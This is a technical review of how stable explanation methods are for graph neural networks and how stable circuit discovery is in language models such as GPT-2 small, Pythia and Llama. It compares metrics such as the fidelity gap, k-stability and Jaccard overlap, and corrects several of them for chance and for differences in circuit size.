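| Grad-CAM | 0.070 | 15.7% |
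| EiG-Search | 0.072 | 42.3% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.12 | 8.2% |

GraphLIME, which adapts LIME to graphs, is the most stable of the six explainers and has the lowest fidelity. Its fidelity is negative, which means that, on average, the model's output was higher on the rest of the molecule than on the explanation.

We can also work out that EiG-Search beat GraphLIME at every level. The gaps above and below an average add up to the same total, so with five levels no single gap can be more than 2.5 times the average gap. EiG-Search's net fidelity was therefore at least 24% at every level, and GraphLIME's was at most −1%. Someone who chose GraphLIME because it is more stable would get worse explanations at every size tested.

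A small gap can occur with high fidelity as well as low. For the GIN on MUTAG, GraphLIME had both the smallest gap of the six explainers (0.030) and the highest net fidelity (41.3%). The lowest fidelity over the five levels would be more useful to report, because in the example above it is 0.5 for the explainer whose fidelity varies and 0.2 for the one whose fidelity is constant.

Net fidelity can also stay the same while the selected edges change completely, so constant net fidelity doesn't mean an explainer is stable. In p-dinitrobenzene, which has two interchangeable nitro groups, an explainer that searches again for each size might select the three bonds of one group at size 3, and the three bonds of the other group plus an irrelevant ring bond at size 4. The net fidelity is the same both times, but the selections have no bond in common.

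Conversely, net fidelity can jump even when the selections are nested. In the three-edge model, the gradient ranking's net fidelity rises from −0.6 at k = 1 to 0.4 at k = 2.

It therefore makes sense to report the overlap between selections as well as the fidelity at each sparsity level. Plumb and colleagues' nesting score could measure this overlap, as could the share of each smaller selection that the larger one contains. Either measure has to be compared with its chance level. Chen and colleagues report only the fidelity gap.

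### Running the explainer again

*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* gives an example of run-to-run instability. The input is a sentence from a film review, turned into a graph of words and labeled positive, in which the reviewer predicts that the film won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in another, on the same network and sentence. Depending on the run, a reader would think that the network had interpreted the sentence correctly or that it had missed the negation.

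To measure the problem, the researchers ran each explainer five times and computed the average structural Hamming distance between the top-k sets. They also tested a remedy, called alignment. These are the distances on Tree-Grid, the dataset of trees with small grids attached:

| Edges kept | GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer, aligned | PGExplainer | PGExplainer, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
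| 2 | 1.85 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 3.77 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 2.13 | 1.38 | 0.13 |

Run-to-run stability depends on how many edges the user keeps. Two runs of PGExplainer share 69% of their top two edges but 94% of their top four. The runs select mostly the same four edges but rank them differently, so a user who shows four edges would see much less instability than one who shows two.

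Alignment addresses one cause of the instability, which is that several different subgraphs may preserve the prediction. It adds a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{explainer}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{align}}$$

In its simplest form, $L_{\text{align}}$ is the distance between the vectors that the network computes on the full graph and on the explanation. An explanation that leads to the right prediction through different vectors therefore has a higher loss. The version in the table, which did best in most cases, treats the vectors as belonging to clusters and compares their probabilities of belonging to each cluster. The weight $\lambda$ has to be tuned for the dataset, and the researchers searched values between 0.1 and 10.

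On Tree-Grid, alignment raised the share of the top six edges that two runs have in common from 63% to 82% for GNNExplainer and from 89% to 99% for PGExplainer. On a mutagenicity dataset, GNNExplainer improved less, from 60% to 68%, and PGExplainer rose from 72% to 90%. Alignment can't help an explainer choose between two interchangeable nitro groups, because the network computes the same vectors for both.

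An explainer's runs could become more consistent because it makes the same mistake every time, so the researchers also checked accuracy. On the mutagenicity dataset, the AUC for finding the chemical groups that experts consider responsible for mutagenicity rose from 83.7% to 95.9% for PGExplainer and from 74.9% to 79.3% for GNNExplainer.

They also trained a network with a known bias. Each graph consisted of a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel) and a motif (a cycle, a house or a grid), and the motif determined the class. In the biased training set, each motif appeared with one particular base 80% of the time. The network was 99.4% accurate on similarly biased graphs but only 76.5% accurate on graphs with random pairings, so it relied partly on the base.

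PGExplainer's scores for the motif edges had an AUC of 0.71 for an unbiased network and 0.75 for the biased one, so it gave much the same explanations for two networks that worked differently. With alignment, the AUC was 0.80 for the unbiased network and 0.27 for the biased one. This difference reveals the bias but may exaggerate it. A network that used only the base would get about a third of the randomly paired graphs right, so the biased network must still have relied heavily on the motifs.

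### Comparing scores instead of selections

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compare eight graph explainers on tasks that involve single nodes and single edges. Their Stability metric also comes from repeated runs on the same input, but it uses the scores themselves:

$$\text{stability}(s_1,s_2) = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat s_1-\hat s_2\|$$

Here $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$ are the vectors of edge scores from two runs, each scaled to unit length. Nerini and colleagues average this measure over 30 to 100 pairs of runs, stopping once the average settles.

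Six of the eight explainers contain no randomness and scored exactly 1.00. GNNExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on edges, depending on the task. GraphMask, which learns which messages a network doesn't need, scored between 0.80 and 0.89.

The metric is easy to satisfy, so GNNExplainer's high stability by this metric doesn't by itself show that its rankings are stable. An explainer that gave every edge a score of 0.5 plus random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 would rank edges completely at random, but its stability on a large graph would be 0.96. This happens because the ranking depends entirely on the noise, while nearly all of each score is the 0.5, which is the same in every run.

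That result doesn't prove that GNNExplainer's rankings are random, but another test in the same benchmark is also consistent with random rankings. Nerini and colleagues deleted edges in each explainer's order and in random orders, and counted how often the explainer's order lowered the model's output more than the random order did. GNNExplainer's edge order did so in 48 to 60% of comparisons, depending on the task. A random order would do so in about half, or somewhat fewer if there were ties, since ties count against the explainer.

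A score of 1.00 doesn't distinguish good explainers from bad ones either. Gradient times input won 83 to 100% of the same comparisons and the plain gradient won 57 to 68%, though both score 1.00. Nerini and colleagues see their metric as mainly useful for identifying the explainers that a user has to run more than once.

### How far down can a ranking be trusted?

A user who can rerun an explainer may want to know which part of the ranking would survive. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, call their answer k-stability. They run the explainer many times on one input, so that each feature gets a distribution of scores instead of a single one, and then rank the features by average score. The distance between two features' distributions $p$ and $q$ is

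$$d(p,q) = 1-\frac{\int \min\big(p(x),q(x)\big)\,dx}{\int \max\big(p(x),q(x)\big)\,dx}$$

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It is the continuous version of one minus Jaccard overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which the top k features are all separated from one another:

$$k = \max\big\{s : d(p_i,p_j)\ge l \ \text{ for all pairs } i\ne j \text{ in the top } s\big\}$$

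Conti and colleagues set the threshold $l$ to 0.9. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, their averages must be at least 2.67 standard deviations apart to meet it. Two independent scores with averages that far apart come out in the wrong order in about 3% of runs, so this threshold is fairly strict. A lower threshold gives a higher k.

The formal definition covers all pairs in the top s, but the explanation that follows it mentions only features that are next to each other in the ranking. The two versions can give different results when some scores vary much more than others. Suppose three features have scores spread evenly over these ranges:

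| Feature | Range of scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.525 |
| C | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.500 |

The distance is 0.97 between A and B and between B and C, so the version with neighbouring pairs gives k = 3. But A and C overlap almost completely, with a distance of 0.11, so the version with all pairs gives k = 2.

Even k = 2 overstates the stability here, because A outranks B in only 53% of runs if the scores are independent. The distance measures how little two distributions overlap, and a narrow distribution overlaps very little with a wide one even when it lies in the middle of it. So neither version of k-stability guarantees a reliable order when the spreads are very different. Counting how often each feature outranks the next would measure the order's reliability directly, without extra runs.

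In their experiments, Conti and colleagues explained 50 test cases from each of four tabular datasets, with 50 runs per case. They gave LIME and SHAP the same number of samples and the same background data. For a random forest, SHAP usually had the higher k:

| Dataset | SHAP higher | Tied | LIME higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
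| Mobile phones | 84% | 12% | 4% |

Conti and colleagues found the same pattern with three other kinds of model. On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run because the number of samples was large. With few features, a large sample can cover nearly every possible set of them, so random sampling has little effect on the scores. SHAP's lead therefore depends partly on how many samples the user draws. The results also don't show whether SHAP's rankings are better, because, as Conti and colleagues point out, an explainer whose scores settle on arbitrary but distinct numbers would get the maximum k.

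Conversely, an accurate explainer gets a low k if the true importances are close together. When Conti and colleagues fit more features into the same range of importance in synthetic data, k fell. This makes k hard to compare between inputs with different numbers of features. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar effect for text, where rankings were less stable for longer inputs.

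Exact ties are the extreme case. In the three-edge model, edges a and b have the same Shapley value, so their estimates have the same distribution and the distance between them is 0. k never rises above 1 no matter how many samples we use, even though the top two edges are always a and b with enough samples.

Conti and colleagues deal with this in a second version, which requires every feature in the top k to be separated from every feature outside it but ignores the order within the top k. With LIME on the churn data, the top six features passed this test in about 60% of cases, but the top four passed in only about 30%. Showing six features would therefore give a more reproducible selection than showing four. As with PGExplainer on Tree-Grid, the larger explanation is more stable, although some of the gain here may come from leaving fewer features outside the group.

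### Changing the input

Some measures compare explanations of two slightly different inputs. They usually require the model's prediction to stay the same, as in the Stability metric of Yuan and colleagues. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) applied this idea to nine methods, including two that select edges or features at random. They rewired a few of a node's edges or slightly changed its features, explained the prediction again, and measured the distance between the two explanations. Every method kept the top 25% of edges or features.

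Here are the results for four of the methods on a graph of credit-card customers and on Ogbn-arxiv, a citation network. "Unfaithfulness" is the average change in the prediction when the network sees only the selected edges, and lower is better for both measures:

| Method | Credit: instability | Credit: unfaithfulness | Citations: instability | Citations: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.020 | 0.378 | 0.431 |
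| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.376 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.028 | 0.381 | 0.338 |
| GraphMask | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.125 | 0.586 |

If two random selections each keep 25% of the edges, the expected instability is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is the probability that a given edge is in one selection but not the other. GNNExplainer's selections before and after the change were therefore no more alike than two random ones. They were also no more faithful than random selections.

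GraphMask was by far the most stable of the nine methods on both graphs. It was also the most faithful on the credit graph, but the least faithful on the citation network, behind even the random selections. One possible reason is that many of its scores were tied and the software broke the ties in a fixed order, which would make the selections stable regardless of what the model had learned. The results don't show whether this happened.

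GraphMask was also the *least* stable explainer across runs in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues. Both findings can be true because GraphMask has to be trained. Retraining it can change its scores a lot, while a single trained copy may give two similar graphs similar scores.

For explainers with random components, the measure also combines the effect of changing the graph with random variation between runs. GNNExplainer's selections change from run to run even on an unchanged graph, so an instability of 0.375 doesn't show that it is sensitive to small changes in the input. Testing this would require explaining the original graph twice and checking whether those two explanations are closer to each other than to the explanation of the changed graph. Agarwal and colleagues don't report this comparison.

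They also prove upper limits on instability. For the plain gradient, for example, the scores change by at most the change in the input times a constant that depends on the network. None of their measurements exceeded the limits. But the ranking can change even when the scores stay within these limits, because a tiny change in the scores can swap two edges that are nearly tied.

A more basic problem is that the explanation sometimes should change even when the output doesn't. For example, removing edge b from the three-edge model leaves the output at 1.4 but reverses the order in which occlusion ranks a and c. Both rankings are exact, but a measure of this kind would mark occlusion as unstable. The measure is valid only if the same output always has the same reasons behind it, which is often false when edges can replace each other.

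Comparing the explanations edge by edge causes trouble of its own. The changed graph may have different edges, and an explainer that switches between two interchangeable nitro groups would appear completely unstable. Hajiramezanali, Maleki and colleagues (2023), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods*, instead use the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the two explanations as small graphs. In its usual form, it is

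$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,d(a_i,b_j)+\alpha\,\big|C_{ik}-C'_{jl}\big|\Big]\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is how strongly node $i$ of one graph is matched to node $j$ of the other. The term $d(a_i,b_j)$ is the difference between the features of the matched nodes, for example carbon and oxygen. The term $|C_{ik}-C'_{jl}|$ is the difference in structure, since $C_{ik}$ and $C'_{jl}$ record how closely two nodes are connected within each graph. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between features and structure, and the distance is the total for the best possible matching.

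Two nitro groups have a distance of 0 on this measure wherever they are in the molecule. That is right if the groups are interchangeable, but too lenient if the network treats the two positions differently. An explainer that picked a random carbon–carbon bond each time would also look perfectly consistent if the atoms' features were the same.

Hajiramezanali and colleagues tested current explainers on graphs with minor structural changes that left the prediction unchanged, and found that the explainers did not perform well. The objection about replaceable edges applies here too, because a changed explanation could still be correct.

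### Two unrelated uses of the word

Some papers use "stability" for properties that have little to do with any of this. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, use it for how often an explainer finds the same pattern in *different* graphs. They group identical explanations together and calculate the share of graphs that the k most common ones cover:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S_i\in\text{top }k} N_{S_i}$$

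where $N_{S_i}$ is the number of graphs with explanation $S_i$ and $N$ is the number of graphs in total. On BA-2Motifs, where every graph in one class contains a house shape, three explanations from their method covered the whole class at a sparsity of 0.7.

High coverage is a good sign there, because we know those graphs share a pattern. On real molecules, a model may have several reasons for predicting the same class, and an explainer that found all of them would have lower coverage than one that found only the most common.

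Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, fix one explanation and fill in the rest of the input at random, again and again. Each time, they record whether the model still predicts the same class (1) or not (0). Stability is then

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1+\text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the recorded value. This tests the sufficiency of a single explanation, so it is closer to fidelity− than to run-to-run stability.

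$\gamma$ is hard to interpret on its own because it doesn't show how often an explanation preserves the prediction. $Y$ is either 0 or 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25 and $\gamma$ always lies between 0.8 and 1. Explanations that preserve the prediction 90% and 10% of the time both score 0.917, and one that never preserves it scores the maximum of 1. Funke and colleagues acknowledge this last case, and their method maximises the average of $Y$ instead.

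### The measures side by side

In the table below, the last column describes an explainer that would get a perfect score without telling the user anything about the model.

| Measure | What varies | What is compared | Trivial explainer with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity gap of Chen and colleagues | requested sparsity | net fidelity | returns the same random edges at every setting |
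| Nesting score of Plumb and colleagues | explanation size | selected features | ranks features by their order in the data file |
| Hamming distance between runs | random seed | top-k sets | ranks edges by their order in the data file |
| Stability metric of Nerini and colleagues | random seed | scaled scores | scores every edge 0.5 |
| k-stability of Conti and colleagues | random seed | distributions of scores | uses the column number as the score |
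| Instability of Agarwal and colleagues | small changes to the input | selected edges or features | selects the same features for every node |
| Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance | small changes to the graph | node features and structure of the explanations | returns one carbon–carbon bond from every molecule |
| Coverage in *GOAt* | the graph | shape of the explanation | returns the same shape for every graph |
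| Stability in *ZORRO* | the unselected part of the input | whether the prediction survives | selects the whole input |

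## Do circuit rankings in language models show the same instability?

Yes, circuits found in the same language model for the same task often share few edges, and which edges are selected depends on the scoring method, the settings and the data sample. But much of the measured disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Circuits are fairly stable when only the data changes, and two circuits with different edges can sometimes perform the same function.

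### How researchers find a circuit

The models in these studies are transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word's vector separately. These components all read from and add to a shared running total, the residual stream. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output.

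GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Every head has three separate inputs, so each layer has 36 head inputs. In layer $b$, counting from 0, each of these can read from the word embeddings and from the $13b$ components in earlier layers. The MLP can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer, and the final output can read from everything. Mahale adds these up:

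$$\sum_{b=0}^{11}\big[36(1+13b)+(13+13b)\big]+157 = 32{,}491 \text{ edges}$$

The usual test task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the clue to the answer, for example because it uses other names. They run the model on the clean prompt but replace the signal along one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. The change in the output is the edge's importance, so this is a form of occlusion. Scoring every edge this way for 100 prompts takes over three million runs.

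Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores from gradients instead. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$s(u\to v)=(x_u-x_u')^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

where $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x_v$ is the input to component $v$, and $L$ is the output of interest, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". This is gradient times input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so it has the same trouble with saturation. The integrated-gradient variant replaces the single gradient with an average. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the gradient when the input to $v$ is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its corrupted value to its clean one. With $m$ steps,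 the score is the dot product

$$\frac{g(1/m)+g(2/m)+\cdots+g(1)}{m}\cdot(x_u-x_u')$$

On the earlier three-edge model, the two versions disagree about edge c in the same way that gradient times input and integrated gradients do. To get a circuit, the user averages the scores over many prompts and keeps either the top k edges or every edge above a threshold.

Greedy pruning doesn't need a ranking. The best-known version, ACDC, starts from the whole graph, tests one edge at a time and deletes it if the output hardly changes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so an edge $e$ goes if

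$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{C\setminus e}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{C}\big)<\tau$$

where $p$ is the full model's prediction and $p_C$ is the prediction when only the edges in $C$ carry clean signals. (Their printed formula leaves out the second term, but their finished circuits have divergences hundreds of times larger than $\tau$, so the rule must use the increase.) A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

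The result can depend on the order in which edges are tested. In the three-edge model, greedy pruning with a small tolerance deletes whichever of a and b it tests first, so it ends with either {b, c} or {a, c}. These circuits share only one of the three edges, c.

The discovery method that appears to perform best changes with the size of the circuit and with how researchers set that size. On four Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, ACDC recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy at the circuit sizes it had chosen, while the integrated-gradient method recovered 2–15% at the same sizes. Seth and colleagues kept 70% of the components of GPT-2 small for every method, and found that the gradient methods recovered all of the behaviour while ACDC recovered 21%. They attribute ACDC's low result to forcing its circuit to a fixed size.

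### One task and 15,840 sets of choices

Mahale tested how much the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small depends on defensible analysis choices. Mahale combined seven discovery objectives, seven ways to replace the signal on a removed edge, up to four kinds of corrupted prompt, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt styles and five random samples of prompts. Every option came from published code. One of the objectives crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications.

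Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the threshold. The failures included 13 of the 3,960 specifications that used comprehensiveness (the counterpart of fidelity+) and 3,083 of those that used sufficiency (the counterpart of fidelity−). As a result, specifications that used comprehensiveness produced 52% of the circuits that met the threshold, instead of the planned 25%.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. To test whether two analysts would file the same account, Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement described a distributed circuit in the early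 layers (41%), and the next most common described a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%).

Even if all the analysts had agreed in advance to use the same evaluation metric, 59.4% of pairs would still have differed. Fixing any other single choice would have left more than 70% of pairs different.

The circuits themselves had little in common. The median pair had a Jaccard overlap of 4%, and only 1% of pairs had an overlap above 80%.

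### The effect of circuit size

These percentages mix circuits of ten different sizes. The table gives the share of pairs with different statements when both circuits have the same number of edges, and the same share for random circuits:

| Edges | Circuits found | Statements differ | Statements differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
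| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About 60% of the circuits have either 10 or 10,000 edges. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their Jaccard overlap is still only 0.1%. Based on the counts in the table, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of all pairs, so their overlap couldn't exceed 4% even if the larger contained the smaller. So the median of 4% is close to what the size differences alone would produce, and it doesn't show that the analysts' circuits contradict each other. The share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains and the overlap between circuits of the same size would be more informative.

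Controlling for circuit size also reverses the comparison with random circuits. Across all pairs, the statements differed more often for discovered circuits (73.2%) than for random circuits of matching sizes (67.7%). But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs, so it always leads to the same statement, which makes random circuits look stable. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed less often for discovered circuits (27.5%) than for random ones (42.3%).

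The 27.5% figure also needs careful reading because it mostly averages two extremes. Pairs of 10-edge circuits make up 53% of the same-size pairs, and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits another 36%. The 10,000-edge pairs never differ, but a circuit with 31% of the model's edges isn't much of an explanation. Without the two largest sizes, the figures become 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones. The method finds something that random selection doesn't, but two analysts who both want a small circuit would still often file different statements.

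Leaving size out of the statement doesn't remove the disagreement either. With size held fixed, the dominant layers alone differed in 27.1% of pairs.

These results cover only one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but hadn't run it when the paper appeared. A larger model has more layers and components, which could either raise or lower the disagreement.

The size effect also appears in other models and tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) ran seven variants of edge attribution patching on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with a central one. One task was to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. The central circuit for this task had 28 edges, and one variant's 16-edge circuit had a Jaccard overlap of 0.571 with it. That is 16/28, so the smaller circuit lay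 entirely inside the larger. Another variant selected 10 edges and had an overlap of 0.086, which means that only 3 of the 10 were in the central circuit. The difference in size alone doesn't explain this disagreement, and both circuits reproduced the model's prediction on about 80% of prompts.

The same comparison for indirect object identification is less informative, although one overlap was only 0.071. Each of the seven circuits failed to reproduce the model's prediction on 69–82% of prompts, so none was a good explanation.

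### When only the data changes

Even with a single method, a user has to choose a sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate from that sample. For each prompt, they measured the exact effect of individual edges in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its average effect. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the gradient estimate adds noise to the natural variation between prompts.

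Averaging removes much of this noise. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation equal to their average, the mean over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of that average. Edges far from the cut-off will then be reliably selected or left out, but small errors can still change which edges near it are selected.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change by drawing 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset (sampling prompts with replacement) and searching for a circuit in each sample. The average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. It was 0.79 with new datasets from the same source and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, which they tested on only two of the tasks. The difference between 0.56 and 0.79 is odd, because two new datasets should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. Perhaps the new datasets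 were larger, or their prompts were more alike.

Seth and colleagues ran the integrated-gradient method on three random samples of data for each of six language models and two tasks. The average overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92, which they call strong stability, whereas Méloux and colleagues call their own circuits highly unstable.

Most of that contrast disappears once we correct for chance, and the two studies seem to have measured similar stability despite describing it in opposite terms. Seth and colleagues selected whole components instead of edges and kept 70% of them, so two random selections would already have an overlap of 0.54. On Kuncheva's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, their results run from about 0.63 to 0.86. The circuits in Méloux and colleagues' comparison of variants had at most 33 edges, and two random circuits that small would share almost no edges. If their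 bootstrap circuits were of similar size, an overlap of 0.56 corresponds to about 0.72 on the same scale. Both conversions are rough because they start from averages.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Such a threshold has to depend on the circuit's size, because two random circuits that each keep 89% of the edges would also reach 0.8.

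Using more data can also make circuits more stable. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) applied greedy pruning to vision transformers, which classify images. For each class of image, such as "church" or "golf ball", they searched for a circuit 20 times with different images. The average overlap rose steadily to about 0.6–0.8 as they increased the number of images per search from 8 to 128. Of the edges, 34.5% turned up in at least 90% of the searches for the same class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

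Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Their own results suggest that sampling error also plays a part, because the overlap between runs was still rising at 128 images, and more images wouldn't make circuits less interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues make a more general distinction between instability from noise, which more data would reduce, and instability from several equally good circuits, which would remain however much data was used. Low overlap alone doesn't show which kind is present, but plotting overlap against sample size, as Żukowska and colleagues do, can help. If the overlap levels off well below 1 as the sample grows, redundancy is the more likely explanation.

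Circuits may be less stable in larger models. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, the overlap between circuits from repeated samples of the same kind of text fell from 0.79 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.39 in the largest (1.4 billion). The circuits also shrank, from 31% of the edges to 3%, which lowers the overlap expected by chance. With a correction for chance, the overlap falls from about 0.83 to 0.54. Méloux and colleagues also found more variation in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, but Seth and colleagues' results show no such trend. The largest language model in any of these stability tests has 2.8 billion parameters, so the tests provide little evidence about the models that most people use.

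### Keeping the edges that survive

An analyst who doesn't know which settings to trust can try several and keep the edges that recur. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for the last step, pruning. The starting point is an attribution graph for a single prompt, where the nodes are features that a separate network has learned to pick out of the model's activations and the edge weights are estimates of direct effects. CIRCUS prunes this graph under $B$ different settings and gives each edge an inclusion frequency:

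$$s(e)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\big[e\in E_b\big]$$

where $E_b$ is the set of edges that survive setting $b$. An edge that survives six of nine settings scores 0.67. Edges that survive every setting form the core. Those that survive at least half are "contingent", and Parekh treats the rest as noise.

The core adds information only if the selections aren't nested. If they are, the core is just the smallest selection, as happened on all 50 prompts when Parekh used three nested settings with Gemma-2-2B. To avoid this, Parekh combined strict thresholds for nodes with loose ones for edges, and the reverse. With nine such settings, the core was identical to one of the nine selections on only 8 of the 50 prompts, and on none of 20 prompts with Llama-3.2-1B. The nine selections had an average Jaccard overlap of about a third, so changing only the pruning thresholds can change most of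 a circuit, although Parekh chose these thresholds to make the selections differ.

The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived any setting, and computing it added 5.5% to the running time. To test whether the core affects the model's output, Parekh replaced the activations of its nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer. On 20 prompts, this moved the output 57% as far towards the other answer as replacing the nodes of every surviving edge did. Replacing the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

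This caution means the core is usually not the best circuit for a given prompt. The best single setting beat it on 44 of 50 prompts for Gemma and 14 of 20 for Llama, though an analyst wouldn't know in advance which setting that was.

An edge with a high inclusion frequency also isn't necessarily important, since the correlation between inclusion frequency and the effect of removing the edge was only 0.29. Parekh's other measure of importance, the share of total influence that a set of edges carries, is hard to interpret because the shares can sum to more than 100%. In one analysis, the core carried 78% of the total and the contingent edges carried 45%.

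The frequency's main limitation is that it covers only the settings the analyst varies. An edge can survive all nine pruning settings and still disappear with a different scoring method or a different corrupted prompt. In Mahale's grid, fixing the size threshold lowered the share of differing statements only from 73.2% to 70.7%, so most of the disagreement there came from choices that CIRCUS doesn't vary. The frequency could also be computed over those choices, but each would require new attribution scores, adding computation that CIRCUS now largely avoids.

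### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

The two circuits from greedy pruning of the three-edge model, {a, c} and {b, c}, give the same output. An analyst who compared only their edges might conclude that the model has two ways of doing the task, but the circuits differ only because a and b are substitutes and the pruning keeps one of them arbitrarily.

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this instability in real models. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word and ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. They built versions with rarer and more common words, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, by 0.013 to 0.032 in Jaccard similarity. Someone who looked only at the edges could take this as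 evidence that the models process rare words differently.

The circuits nevertheless worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. Circuits extracted repeatedly from one band in this model shared as few as 21% of their edges, yet each worked as well on the other samples' test data as on its own. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions (four bands and a mixture) were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly. Removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to at most 0.4%, so these circuits aren't simply substitutes like {a, c} and {b, c}, where b can still preserve most of the performance after a and c are removed. They seem to contain both necessary edges and interchangeable ones.

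The transfer wasn't perfect. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92% on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being slightly larger.

Two of their other tests are weaker than they look. In the first, they report that edges found in only one band help the other bands nearly as much as their own, and that 97% of the benefit carries over in the largest model. But in all five models, the reported benefit equals the entire gap between the edges common to every condition and the full circuit. They therefore seem to have added all the remaining edges, not only the band-specific ones, so this is another test of whether whole circuits transfer. In the second test, they replaced the model's internal state at the last word with the state from another band, and the output followed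 the replacement at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. Late in the network, that state already contains the answer, so the output would follow it however the model had computed the answer.

A positive control makes their conclusion more credible. They trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and using the same procedure, they found that those circuits differed in function as well as in structure. They also checked how much the result depends on strict evaluation. Almost any two circuits would look equivalent under a test that keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected edges. In the largest model, switching to that test raises the accuracy of the common edges by 85 percentage points.

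Mahale reached the opposite conclusion from a different test, which checks whether two circuits get the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits with unrelated errors would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance from the two circuits' accuracies. Kappa was 0.015 overall and no higher than 0.047 at any circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

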